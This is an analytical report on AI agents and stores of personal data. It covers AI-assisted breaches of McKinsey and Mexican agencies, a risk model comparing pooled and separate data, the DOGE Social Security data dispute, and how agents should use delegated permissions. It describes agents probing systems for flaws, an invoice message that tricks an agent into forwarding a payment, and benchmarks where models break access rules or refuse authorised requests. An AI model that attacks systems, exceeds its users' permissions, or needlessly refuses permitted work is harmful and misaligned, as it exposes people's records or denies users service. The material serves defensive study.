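CodeWall's agent took two hours on McKinsey's platform, while the second OPM intruder spent two months in the network before taking any investigation files. The comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because parts of the platform required no login, whereas the OPM intruder had to cross a network to find the files. The Mexican campaign, which also involved moving between internal systems, lasted about seven weeks. That is shorter than the 76-day Equifax intrusion but still long enough for a defender to notice.

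The Spanish agency argues that AI gives defenders less time to spot and contain an attack. That may be true of a single break-in, but it describes the Mexican case less well, because the tax authority found no sign of an intruder even when it checked afterwards.

The gain in scale is clearer. One person got into nine government bodies in those seven weeks, if Gambit is right, and another got into 27 companies. Bloomberg also cites Amazon researchers who found that a small group had used AI tools to help break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. Skilled groups could always attack many targets, but a single operator with a few thousand dollars could not easily have done so before. The change affects organisations that were once too small or uninteresting to be worth an expert's time.

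Agents also make up for some of an intruder's lack of skill. President Lee said it had become possible to hack with AI "even without specialized skills". Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes an inexperienced intruder who breached 14 companies with two coding agents. But the intruder left what Fadilpašić calls "a few gaping holes" in the work. An agent can supply the technical steps while its operator still makes beginner's mistakes that investigators can use to catch the intruder.

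For large stores of personal data, a model's ability to sort stolen files may matter most. A thief who copies hundreds of servers still has to find the useful files. If an analyst needed an hour to produce each of the 2,597 reports in the Mexican case, the whole set would take one person about 65 working weeks. A model can do it in a small fraction of that time, and in Mexico the operator got the results soon enough to use them in the same campaign. GPT-4.1 was an old model by late 2026, so an intruder today would probably get better reports.

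Scanned letters, free-text notes and badly labelled folders used to be somewhat protected because going through them took work. In the hypothetical benefits office, a thief might once have taken the table of bank accounts and ignored the claimants' letters. With a language model, the thief can search the letters for people who mention an illness, a violent partner or a recent inheritance.

Security researchers disagree about how central the AI was in Mexico. Check Point calls it the "operational core" of the attack rather than a productivity tool running in the background. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tracks related intrusions in Latin America and describes attackers who used several language models to troubleshoot problems. Gambit's figures fit Check Point's view better, because a tool that generates and runs three quarters of the activity is doing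 more than troubleshooting. But the figures do not show what the operator could have done without the AI. Judging that would require knowing the operator's skill, and nobody has identified the operator.

### What stayed the same

The weaknesses were familiar. Gambit found signs that the Mexican intruder had exploited at least 20 specific flaws, and Valverde's article points to poor credential management. CodeWall calls the main flaw at McKinsey "one of the oldest bug classes in the book". D'Angelo concludes that the incident was an ordinary failure of application security that happened to reach an AI system, since nobody had to trick Lilli's model. In *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque*, Vázquez Paredes (2026) reports that the Spanish agency similarly holds that AI creates no new threats but increases the speed, scale and adaptability of techniques attackers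 already use.

Gambit draws the opposite lesson. "No amount of prevention investment would have made this attack impossible," it writes, because any complex organisation will have some opening that an AI can find and build on. It may well be right that prevention can't rule out a break-in, since no large organisation can fix every flaw. But its argument ignores how much the intruder can reach from the opening, which also determines the damage, as it did at Equifax. An agent that enters the benefits office through a caseworker's login can sort one district's records very quickly, but it can't reach the others.

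Agents make old flaws matter more, and on this point Gambit has a better case than the Spanish agency's formula allows. An organisation that had closed most of its openings could once hope that an intruder would give up before finding the last one. In the Spanish case, the agent reportedly kept searching the application until it found a flaw. CodeWall says Lilli had been running for more than two years and that McKinsey's own scanners had missed the problem. If so, the agent found a well-known type of flaw that routine checks had not. When each attempt takes little effort, leaving a few known weaknesses open is riskier, though defenders can run the same kind of agent against their own systems first.

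The intruders in publicly known cases of agent use were probably less careful than those in cases that never became public. Gambit learned of the Mexican campaign because the operator's conversations with Claude were publicly accessible, and the inexperienced intruder whom Fadilpašić describes was careless too. A careful operator would leave the victim only logins and queries to examine, and the victim might never suspect an agent.

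## Does joining separate data sets raise the risk?

Joining data sets makes thefts rarer and larger, but does not by itself raise the number of records an organisation should expect to lose. It also gives the thief many facts about each person instead of a few. Whether this is worse than keeping the data sets separate depends mostly on how well the organisation guards the joined store, how hard intruders try to get into it and whether the original stores stay in use. Joining, or aggregation, includes both bringing data sets into one place and making them searchable together, as an office does when it connects one data agent to several stores.

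Much of the recent argument comes from the United States, where President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to modernise federal technology. DOGE teams then worked inside agencies. According to GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026), Trump's executive order required agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and called for agencies' systems to work together more easily.

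### The case for keeping data apart

In his June 2025 *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that keeping data sets separate protects them. In his account, the power of data depends on how it is organised as well as how much there is, and keeping records in many agencies limits what both intruders and the government can do with them.

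Tax returns are kept separate from other records partly so that people will trust the tax office and pay, and US law restricts who may see them. A return can reveal a home address or the name of a child's school. Health records may show treatment for a mental illness, and payment records may suggest a gambling problem. Someone who holds all of these, along with a list of people in sensitive jobs, can search for targets to blackmail. The OPM files were also dangerous because each one already combined information about an applicant's relatives, debts and personal history.

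Schneier compares a well-designed system to an office building where each person's key opens only their own room. Joining the data turns the rooms into one hall, so any stolen key opens everything. Equifax had separate databases, but it left the passwords to 48 of them where the attackers could find them.

His other main claim is that pooling data attracts more attacks. He calls the data that DOGE was combining a "honeypot" and says that someone with a Russian internet address tried to log in to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) with DOGE staff's correct passwords almost as soon as the staff received them. This is weak evidence because it comes from a whistleblower at the board, the attempts failed, and the board's records were not a pool. GAO later found no sign-ins by DOGE accounts in the board's logs, but it examined a period that began in mid-April 2025, and the whistleblower's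 allegations concern March. The board's inspector general was investigating the allegations.

Schneier also warns that errors spread when data sets are joined. If the hypothetical benefits office wrongly recorded a housing claimant as dead, separate systems might stop only the housing payment, while a joined store could stop the disability and child benefits too. Joining the data could also expose the mistake, because the claimant's disability record would show a recent medical visit. The outcome depends on whether the office responds to a mismatch by checking the records or by stopping payments.

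### The case for joining it

Fraud detection is the best-documented benefit of joining data sets. In Britain, the Connect system and the check for duplicate cost-of-living payments both depend on linking records from different sources. The Trump administration argued that DOGE needed Social Security records to find waste and fraud, according to Fortune (2025). A news story republished by Rep. Larson's office mentions a more specific aim, which was to stop improper payments connected to people who had died.

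The argument is sound in general, but the evidence for this use was thin. Ellen Hollander, the federal judge hearing a lawsuit over the data, called DOGE's work at the Social Security Administration (SSA) a "fishing expedition" based on "little more than suspicion" of fraud. The administration also gave varying reasons for consolidating data. NPR's *Whistleblower says Trump officials copied millions of Social Security numbers* lists efficiency, fraud and immigration enforcement among them, and describes some of the administration's explanations as inconsistent.

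Catching fraud often doesn't require a permanent pool of data. The British cost-of-living check needed one list. If the benefits office wants to know whether anyone is claiming housing benefits in two districts, it can compare names, birth dates and addresses, without medical notes, and then delete the comparison. A permanent pool makes more sense for fraud that appears only as a pattern across many sources, such as when a group of companies shares directors, addresses and card payments. Even then, investigators need only the fields that show the links.

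Pooling can also reduce the number of copies. If ten stores each hold a person's name, birth date and Social Security number, a thief only has to break into the least protected one. A single master file would leave one target, provided that the organisations delete their own copies.

Finally, a large store can afford better protection. In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee defending his agency's security, SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano (2025) listed more than 300 security staff, round-the-clock monitoring, yearly audits of its cloud systems and at least three approvals before anyone gets standard access to personal data. He was not arguing for pooling, but if ten agencies split those 300 people evenly, each would have 30, which may be too few to monitor a network at all hours.

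AI agents have probably strengthened this argument, because a store's small size no longer deters an intruder who can automate the work. If Gambit is right about Mexico, separation made the thief break in nine times, but the thief still ended up with a large collection. On the other side, OPM had a very large store and defended it badly, so the fact that size makes good security affordable doesn't ensure that anyone will pay for it.

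### Ten stores or one pool

Suppose a government keeps ten kinds of record, such as tax, housing and health, about the same million people. Each kind is in a separate store of 1 million records, and each store has a 2% chance per year that an intruder steals everything in it. The government could instead put all 10 million records in one pool with the same 2% chance.

The expected loss, meaning the average over many years, is the same either way:

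- Ten stores: 10 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 records a year.
- One pool: 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 200,000 records a year.

At least one theft is much more likely with ten separate stores than with the pool. If the ten stores fail independently, the chance that none has a theft in a year is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of at least one theft, compared with 2% for the pool. Over a decade, the chance is 87% for the separate stores and 18% for the pool. But a theft from the pool takes ten times as many records as a theft from one store, and the ten records on each person are already linked.

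Each of the million people faces an 18% yearly chance of losing at least one record with separate stores, or a 2% chance of losing all ten with a pool. The pool is safer if every store holds the person's Social Security number, because the first theft then causes much of the harm. Separate stores are safer if the harm comes from combining records, such as an illness with a debt and a sensitive job. The chance that two or more of ten independent stores will be robbed in the same year is only about 1.6%, and even then the thieves might be different people.

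Small changes to the assumptions upset the tie.

| Assumption | Expected yearly loss, ten stores | Expected yearly loss, pool |
|---|---|---|
| Same 2% chance of theft everywhere | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Better defences cut the pool's chance to 1% | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Extra attention from intruders raises the pool's chance to 4% | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| The ten original stores stay in use beside the pool | 200,000 | 400,000 |
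| Walls inside the pool hold a thief to a tenth of it | 200,000 | 20,000 |

The table counts records and does not include the extra harm of linking them. If the theft of a linked record does twice as much harm as the theft of a separate one, the pool has to be half as likely to suffer a theft, at 1% a year, for the expected harm to be the same as with separate stores.

Pooling the data reduces the expected loss only if security improves by a larger factor than the number of serious attempts grows. Suppose the pool's better security halves the chance that any one attempt succeeds, but the pool draws three times as many serious attempts. Its yearly chance of theft then rises to about 3%, and its expected loss to 300,000 records.

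Schneier gives no figures for that growth. A spy service would plausibly work harder to steal one file on everybody than a tenth of it, and the OPM theft fits this. Criminals who want payment data may care less about size, because data on a million people is already enough to sell. Cheap AI agents might also make size matter less, since an intruder who can attack every store has less need to choose. The available cases can't settle the matter because they include only successful thefts, and nobody has counted the failed attempts on large and small stores in a comparable way.

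The 18% also assumes that the stores fail independently, which may be the least realistic assumption in the example. If the ten stores share a password, a supplier or an unpatched program, the same intruder can get into all of them, as happened with many of the Snowflake customers' separate warehouses. If getting into one store always means getting into all ten, the government runs the same risk as if it had pooled the data, without the benefits of pooling.

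A data agent can have the same effect as pooling without anyone moving a record. If the government gives one agent a login that can read all ten stores, whoever takes control of the agent gets what a pool would have held. A 2% yearly chance of that would add 200,000 to the expected loss, the same as keeping the originals beside a pool. Apart from theft, such an agent may also let an authorised user work out protected facts from permitted questions.

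Access limits within the pool make the largest difference in the table, and with them the choice between separating and pooling data matters less. If each login opens only a tenth of the data, the pool has most of the protection that Schneier wants to keep and can still have one good security team. But someone with administrative rights over the pool can usually open all of it, whereas ten separate agencies have ten sets of administrators.

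### The Social Security file

A dispute over the Numident, SSA's master file of applications for Social Security cards, centres on administrators' rights. The file holds names, birth details, citizenship, race, and parents' names and Social Security numbers. The dispute is mainly about an extra copy of this one file, so it bears more on copies and controls than on joining data sets. However, CyberScoop describes a September 2025 report on DOGE that drew on whistleblowers' disclosures about an alleged attempt at SSA to build a "master database" from several agencies' data.

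Unions and a retirees' group sued in February 2025 to keep DOGE from accessing SSA's records. Judge Hollander temporarily barred SSA from giving DOGE access to personal data on March 20, then issued an injunction in April. The Supreme Court allowed the access on June 6.

On August 26, 2025, lawyers for Charles Borges, SSA's chief data officer, sent Congress the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025). The disclosure alleges that four days after the Supreme Court's decision, a DOGE-linked employee asked for a cloud environment to hold a copy of the Numident. Career security staff rated the plan very high risk, warned of a "catastrophic impact" if anyone gained unauthorised access, and recommended against using real data. Michael Russo, another DOGE-linked official, approved the copy on June 25. In July the agency's chief information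 officer, Aram Moghaddassi, who had come from DOGE, accepted the risk and wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk".

Borges alleged that the copy lacked independent monitoring and that nobody outside the former DOGE group could see what its users were doing. He did not allege a theft, and his lawyers wrote that such a project is not inherently dangerous with proper controls. Borges could not see into the environment himself, so he learned much of this from colleagues' reports and documents. The evidence of the warning and the approval is still fairly strong, because NPR's reporters saw the risk assessment and Moghaddassi's decision.

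The disclosure also described access that would have been hard to trace. Some permissions that DOGE staff received in March 2025 reportedly identified a piece of equipment instead of a person, and some let staff change data. An investigator might then know which machine had altered a record but not who was using it.

On the same day, SSA replied that it knew of no compromise and that the data sat in a long-standing environment "walled off from the internet", according to Axios' *Whistleblower warns of massive Social Security data risk*. Bisignano wrote in the letter of September 16 that the agency's acting security chief had concluded that the allegation was unfounded, that the server had historically held this data under continuous monitoring, and that nobody had moved the Numident to a private cloud.

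Both sides place the data inside SSA's own section of Amazon's cloud, so part of their disagreement is about wording. The main dispute is over who controlled that environment. Borges's lawyers cite an employee's message saying that two cloud accounts belonging to Moghaddassi were "self-administered" and outside the management of the division that normally runs SSA's cloud. Bisignano's letter does not address those accounts. An outside test could have resolved the question, but his answer relied on the agency's own review.

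**The January 2026 admissions.** On January 16, 2026 the Justice Department corrected statements that the government had made to Judge Hollander. A lawyer for the plaintiffs, Swift (2026), in *AFSCME v. SSA*, sent the correction to the appeals court. The Justice Department's lawyers were passing on what SSA had told them, and SSA made these admissions:

- Between March 7 and 17, 2025, DOGE staff at SSA shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company that SSA had not approved for storing its data. SSA could not tell what they had shared or whether it was still there.
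- On March 3 a DOGE team member emailed an encrypted file, probably containing the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, to the Department of Homeland Security, with copies to a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE employee at the Labor Department. SSA could not open the file, and did not know whether those two people had the password.
- On the morning of March 24, four days after the judge's order, a team member was still searching the Numident for personal data.
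- A team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. SSA had seen no evidence that anyone gave the group its data.

These events took place before the copy that Borges described, and the correction does not mention the copy. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence in writing that the filing "seemingly confirmed" Borges's allegations. The filing confirmed that DOGE staff had handled SSA data outside the rules, which makes his account more believable but does not prove it.

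The admissions do more to weaken the argument for one well-defended store. Despite the round-the-clock monitoring Bisignano had described, SSA learned of the Cloudflare sharing only from records it obtained in or after October 2025, at least six months later. Two Democratic senators, Whitehouse and Wyden (2026), point out that Bisignano assured them on January 6 that nobody had accessed Numident data without authorisation. SSA had already told the Justice Department of its concerns in December, and the correction came on January 16. Bisignano's assurance is hard to reconcile with the searches of March 24.

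In March 2026 the Washington Post reported an anonymous whistleblower's complaint about a former DOGE software engineer at SSA. According to *New Social Security whistleblower alleges DOGE worker improperly accessed data* (2026), a news story republished by Rep. Larson's office, the complaint alleged that the engineer had told co-workers at his new job with a government contractor that he had the Numident and a file of death records, at least one of them on a thumb drive, and planned to share the data with his employer. The files cover more than 500 million living and dead people. SSA said that the agency, the engineer and the company had all denied the allegation. SSA's inspector general opened an inquiry. Government lawyers told the court that the Post had not independently confirmed the accusation.

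If the allegation were true, the failure would be different in kind from the Cloudflare sharing, because no later control can reach data on a thumb drive. File size also matters less than it once did, since a pocket-sized drive can hold both databases.

In April 2026 a federal appeals court voted nine to six to cancel the April 2025 injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm, but the majority called the January admissions "alarming". Nine judges also agreed that giving DOGE people's personal data was enough of a harm for the plaintiffs to sue, and compared it to an intrusion on privacy. Judge Hollander of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland recounts the decision in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (2026), an order that allowed the plaintiffs to start collecting evidence.

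The government argued in the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) that the case was moot because SSA no longer had a DOGE team. Hollander (2026) rejected that motion on June 26 in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*. These rulings concern who may sue and who must hand over evidence, and they contain no finding on whether anyone misused the Numident copy or took it on a thumb drive.

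In July Whitehouse and Wyden wrote that SSA had still not established what data its staff had shared through Cloudflare or in the encrypted file, and asked whether it had carried out a full forensic audit. On November 11, 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight sued SSA for records. *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the group wants emails between senior officials and DOGE staff, and messages that mention thumb drives or "god-level" access. According to the lawsuit, SSA had produced nothing in response to the group's requests. A win would only give outsiders documents they could use to judge the allegations.

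Borges's disclosure, the January correction and the senators' letter describe employees searching, copying and sharing the Social Security data, not an AI agent querying it. Schneier told Congress that DOGE had taken data from various agencies partly to train AI systems, and Borges's lawyers cited reporting that DOGE might want Social Security data for that purpose. Training a model differs from letting an agent run queries, and neither statement establishes that anyone did either with the Numident.

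### What GAO found at other agencies

GAO's report of September 29, 2026 covers six agencies other than SSA. Its auditors spent 18 months asking which systems DOGE teams could access and whether the agencies had controlled that access. Four agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, which contained personal data and were used for contracts, grants, staff records and finances. GAO could not determine whether the teams could view or change that data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about access.

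The evidence on safeguards was also limited. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau showed that six DOGE members had attended a privacy briefing and that four had finished security training, but gave no evidence for the rest. The Education Department supplied signed rules of behaviour for five of its six members and did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth. The Securities and Exchange Commission showed that one member's background check was under way and that another member had been checked in 2017, but not whether that person had passed.

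Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reports that three agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding information from GAO. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's lawyer argued that GAO lacked the authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member, and the consumer bureau complained of an "undue burden". GAO rejected these arguments and noted that agencies had routinely given it this kind of information before.

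GAO found that Congress and the public have no assurance that the controls at the six agencies worked, though it did not find that anyone stole or altered data. Anyone comparing a pool with separate stores needs some idea of how likely a breach is. The 2% in the example is invented, and GAO could not collect the basic facts needed to estimate a real figure for these systems.

GAO made more progress at the Treasury and published its report in April 2026. A DOGE team there had broad access to information in three federal payment systems between January 20 and April 11, 2025, before the Treasury had fully put the necessary controls in place. One team member sent payment information to DOGE staff at another agency without encrypting it or getting approval. GAO attributed the lapse partly to the missing controls. It made six recommendations, and by September the Treasury had carried out none of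 them.

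## Whose permissions does an agent use when it queries a database?

An agent can query a database with its own permissions, using a service account that all its users share, or it can use delegated access to query with the permissions of the person asking. The choice determines how many people's records one mistake or one stolen key can expose, and whether the database can distinguish one person's queries from another's.

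### One request under each arrangement

Suppose each caseworker in the hypothetical benefits office has 300 current clients. Caseworkers can now read every record in their district, but the office could limit them to their own clients. An agent on a service account that can read the whole store has access to the records of 2 million people, about 6,700 times as many as a caseworker limited to their own clients.

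A caseworker signs in to a chat program and asks the agent which of their clients are due for a review this month. The chat program has the caseworker's identity from the sign-in. If the agent uses a service account, though, it queries the database under its own login. That login may read everything, so the database returns whatever the query asks for. The agent has to include a condition in the query that limits the results to the caseworker's 300 clients. If it leaves the condition out, the database returns records from all forty districts. The database log shows that the agent's account ran the query, but nothing that connects the query to the caseworker.

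With delegated access, the chat program sends proof of the caseworker's identity along with the query. This proof is usually a token, a digital key that should expire soon. The database checks the caseworker's permissions instead of the agent's. If the agent leaves the condition out of its query, it still gets at most 300 records, and the log records the query under the caseworker's name.

The caseworker's limits must also apply when the agent passes work to another agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires cryptographic proof at every step that the authority comes from a permission a human gave. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes what happens when the limits are lost. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave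 it permission only to read. The payment goes through because the payment system can check that the finance agent's login is valid, but not whether anyone authorised the payment.

### The confused deputy

An agent on a service account can easily become a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority to do something the person directing it isn't allowed to do. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics, and the billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging notes, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler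 did, and it overwrote the bills.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the confused-deputy problem to four conditions: the user lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the request causes the deputy to use the permission. None of these requires malice. A caseworker who asks an agent about a client and gets the medical notes of someone with the same name in another district has met all four. In a less innocent example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and an agent that has access for administrative work supplies them.

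The idea fits agents even better than compilers. A compiler follows a fixed procedure, so a programmer can add the missing check once. *Authorization Architectures* points out that an agent's decision depends on how someone words a request and can change from one run to the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally do not train models to question whether a user has the authority to give an instruction.

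Often the agent also lacks the information it would need to apply the user's permissions. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects language models to chat channels and tools, and three related programs. None of the four gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user was allowed to do. OpenClaw's security policy describes it as a personal assistant with "one trusted operator". The design is reasonable for that use, since the only user is also the owner, but it would not suit an office with 800 caseworkers.

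*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) found a related gap in three toolkits that developers use to build agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Each lets the developer choose which tools an agent has. None checks by default whether a particular use of a tool is allowed, so an agent with a tool for changing claimants' bank details could change anybody's. The audit covered default settings in public code, and developers can add the check themselves.

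### Rules that a database can enforce

Databases have long had ways to limit what each user sees. Role-based access control gives permissions to jobs instead of individuals. The benefits office might create a housing caseworker role that can read incomes but not medical notes, and give it to everyone who does that job.

Roles work well for whole tables and columns, but a rule like "own clients only" would need a separate role for each of the 800 caseworkers. With row-level security, a single rule on the claims table makes the database return a record only if the person asking is its assigned caseworker. The database applies the rule to every query, however the agent wrote it. When a manager moves a client to another caseworker, access moves too, because the rule looks up the assignment in the record. The rule is an example of attribute-based access control, in which permission depends on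 facts about the person and the record.

Lahjouji and Colaco explain that purpose-based access control compares the reason for a request with the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. For example, if a claimant supplies medical notes to support a disability claim, the database could release them for deciding that claim but withhold them from a housing fraud check, even if the same employee handles both.

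The weak point is that someone has to state the purpose. An employee can be disciplined for giving a false reason, but an agent can produce a plausible reason for any query. It would be safer to take the purpose from the case the employee has open on screen. Database researchers have mostly built such controls into the database or the software in front of it, according to *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026).

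### What breaks when the rule is only an instruction

If the agent keeps using the service account, a rule in its instructions, such as "show caseworkers only their own clients", won't reliably restrict what it retrieves. The agent will usually comply, but it may leave the condition out of a complicated query, or a persistent user may persuade it to make an exception. Anyone who can edit the instructions can also delete the rule, as CodeWall's agent could have done on McKinsey's platform.

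Access checks also need to happen before the agent fetches a record. If the agent fetches a forbidden record and then decides not to show it, the record has already reached the model. Ahmed, whose work on database agents places access checks outside the language model, argues that the system should apply them even before it asks the user to choose between people with the same name. Otherwise, a caseworker could learn from the list of matching names who else claims benefits.

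Ahmed tested two agents on 21 questions about invented data, asked by users in four roles. The agent that ran its queries directly broke the access rules seven times, while the agent with checks outside the model never broke them. Both were right on 90% of the questions they attempted. The study is small and Ahmed built both agents, so it shows that such checks can work but gives little evidence of how often an agent without them would fail in a real office.

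### Do language models respect roles when told to?

Models often follow access limits, and newer models do so more often, but none in three recent studies was reliable enough to replace a rule in the database.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of plain-language questions paired with correct database queries. They gave each of 233 databases four roles, ranging from full read access to access to only a few harmless tables. This produced about 55,000 test questions, and a simple program determined which ones each role could answer. The models were given the role's permissions and had to write a query or refuse.

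When GPT-4o-mini both wrote the query and checked it against the role's permissions, it refused 71% of the forbidden questions on Spider and 76% on the harder BIRD questions. Klisura and colleagues then had a second model do the checking, and GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates rose to 86% on Spider and 95% on BIRD. However, more than a fifth of its BIRD refusals still blocked questions that the role was entitled to ask. On Spider, DeepSeek-R1 let through more forbidden questions with the second model than without it (13% against 8%), though it wrongly refused far fewer legitimate ones.

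Extra training helped mainly on questions similar to the training examples. The researchers scored refusals from 0 to 1, counting both missed and mistaken ones. A Mistral model trained on Spider examples scored 0.93 on other Spider questions and 0.66 on BIRD. Every method did worse with longer access policies. The two-model design's score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. A benefits office's rules would probably be long, and they would also be messier than those in the test, which were complete and never contradicted one another. However, the models tested were small or are now old, so larger, newer ones might do better.

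*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) tested 13 models using Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, the last a harder set modelled on company databases. A language model proposed plausible job roles for each of 53 databases, and four people with database experience reviewed them. This produced 21,502 pairs of a question and a role. Fei and Yang also ran a small trial, with 298 pairs, in which roles could see only certain rows. The table shows the share of all questions on which each model broke the rules.

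| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench | Row rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 29.7% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |

The column on row rules comes closest to the benefits office, where caseworkers differ mainly in whose records they may see. GPT-5 did well on these rules, breaking them on just over 2% of questions, but it also wrongly refused 9%. If 800 caseworkers each asked one question a day and the 2% rate carried over, the agent would still break the rules about 17 times a day.

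Not every violation in these figures is a leak, however. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini broke the rules on about 194 of 1,534 questions, but it tried to read a forbidden column in only about 69 of them. In nearly all the others, it should have refused but instead wrote a query using permitted columns, which amounts to answering a different question. That could mislead the person asking, but it doesn't expose any forbidden data.

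Fei and Yang also tried hiding the names of the forbidden columns from the models. Three models then tried to read those columns about half as often or less, but GPT-5-mini tried 144 times instead of 69, by guessing the names it could not see. Hiding column names therefore does not replace blocking access to the data.

Siu and colleagues tested ten models released by spring 2026 on actions such as emailing a file, not on database queries. Each of their 135 tests pairs two cases that have the same request but differ in one fact, such as whether the user has permission. A model passes only if it acts in one case and refuses in the other. When the models had no information about permissions, as in the four programs the researchers examined, they passed 5.8% of the pairs, mostly by chance, because their input was the same in both cases.

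When given a list of the user's permissions and a label showing who wrote each document, the models passed 49% of the tests. They refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but carried out only about 63% of authorised ones, roughly the same as before. They often refused because the data seemed sensitive ("this is HR data"), regardless of who was asking. GPT-5.4 refused almost every unauthorised request but also many legitimate ones, while Grok 4.20 carried out 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones.

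Siu and colleagues then calculated that the models would pass 63% of the pairs if a check outside the model blocked every unauthorised action. Such a check cannot make a model carry out a request it wrongly refused.

Even when the database enforces access rules, an agent is more useful if its model can take them into account. Fei and Yang give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most per employee. The agent writes a correct query, and the database rejects it because the analyst isn't allowed to see employee data. No data leaks, but the analyst gets an error. A better agent would have explained the refusal or found a permitted way to answer.

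### One supplier's keys to hundreds of companies

The Salesloft Drift thefts show how far shared access can extend beyond one organisation. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and intruders used its stored tokens to take customer records from Salesforce. According to Larsen and colleagues, the intruders exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and 18, 2025, including details of users, sales and support cases. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems, such as Snowflake. They did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

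The theft began with Drift's owner, Salesloft. The law firm McDermott reports in *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* that Salesloft confirmed intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens. If they took the tokens in that period, the tokens still worked in August. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft asked customers in a notice that day to reconnect the two products but did not mention the theft. Google published its warning six days later.

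News reports often put the number of victims at 700. Hundreds of organisations were exposed, but fewer may have lost data. Google's own report refers only to "numerous" companies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* put the figure at "up to 700" customers. The count of 165 organisations in the Snowflake case is uncertain for the same reason.

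The AI mattered because companies had given its supplier lasting access to their customer records. Nobody had to trick the chat agent, so this was not a confused deputy attack. Google advised these companies to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", which suggests that Salesforce treated the connection as a single user at each company, whoever was chatting on the website. Drift's email connection was narrower, because its tokens opened only mailboxes that someone had specifically connected. The intruders reached "a very small number" of accounts through it, though perhaps only because few customers used that feature.

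Delegated access would not have prevented this theft if Drift had stored a long-lasting token for every employee. It limits the damage from a stolen token only when the token expires soon after the query it was issued for.

### The cost of giving each user their own access

Organisations have practical reasons to keep a shared account. Many older systems were built around one, so the benefits office's 800 caseworkers may have no database logins of their own. The office's scanned letters probably sit in a folder with no record of which caseworker may read which letter. To replace the shared account, someone would have to write an access rule for every table, and Klisura and colleagues note that real organisations' access rules are often incomplete or ambiguous. Permissions also change while an agent is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends interrupting a running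 agent when a permission is withdrawn, which is harder to build than a check at the start.

Narrower access can also make answers worse. If the office limits caseworkers to their own clients, an agent that counts the families in the district who have waited more than thirty days will find a handful instead of 312. Fei and Yang point out that some databases report an error when a query requests data it isn't permitted to return, while others silently hide part of the result. Silently hiding data is worse here, because the caseworker would believe the low number. Ahmed suggests the agent should refuse, ask the user to narrow the question, or give the permitted part and explain what is missing. The office could also give caseworkers a separate table of district totals without names.

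For some work, no individual user has the right permissions. The office's fraud scoring program has to compare claims across caseworkers, because no one caseworker would see thirty claims from the same flat. It needs its own account, but that account can be limited to the addresses and bank details the program compares, with no access to the medical notes.

The objection is weaker for caseworkers' everyday questions, because the office does not need 800 new logins to start. The chat program can keep the shared account and pass the caseworker's name to the database at the start of each session, where a row-level rule can use it. This protects clients only if the agent cannot change the name.

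The results from Siu and colleagues also suggest that much of the lost usefulness comes from the models, not from enforcement. Their outside check blocked only unauthorised actions, yet the models still failed about 37% of authorised requests. The test assumed that each person's permissions matched their job exactly. In a real office, a caseworker covering for a sick colleague might have to wait for someone to update the assignments, and would probably ask to go back to the shared account.

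## How can text in a form, ticket or document turn an agent against the store?

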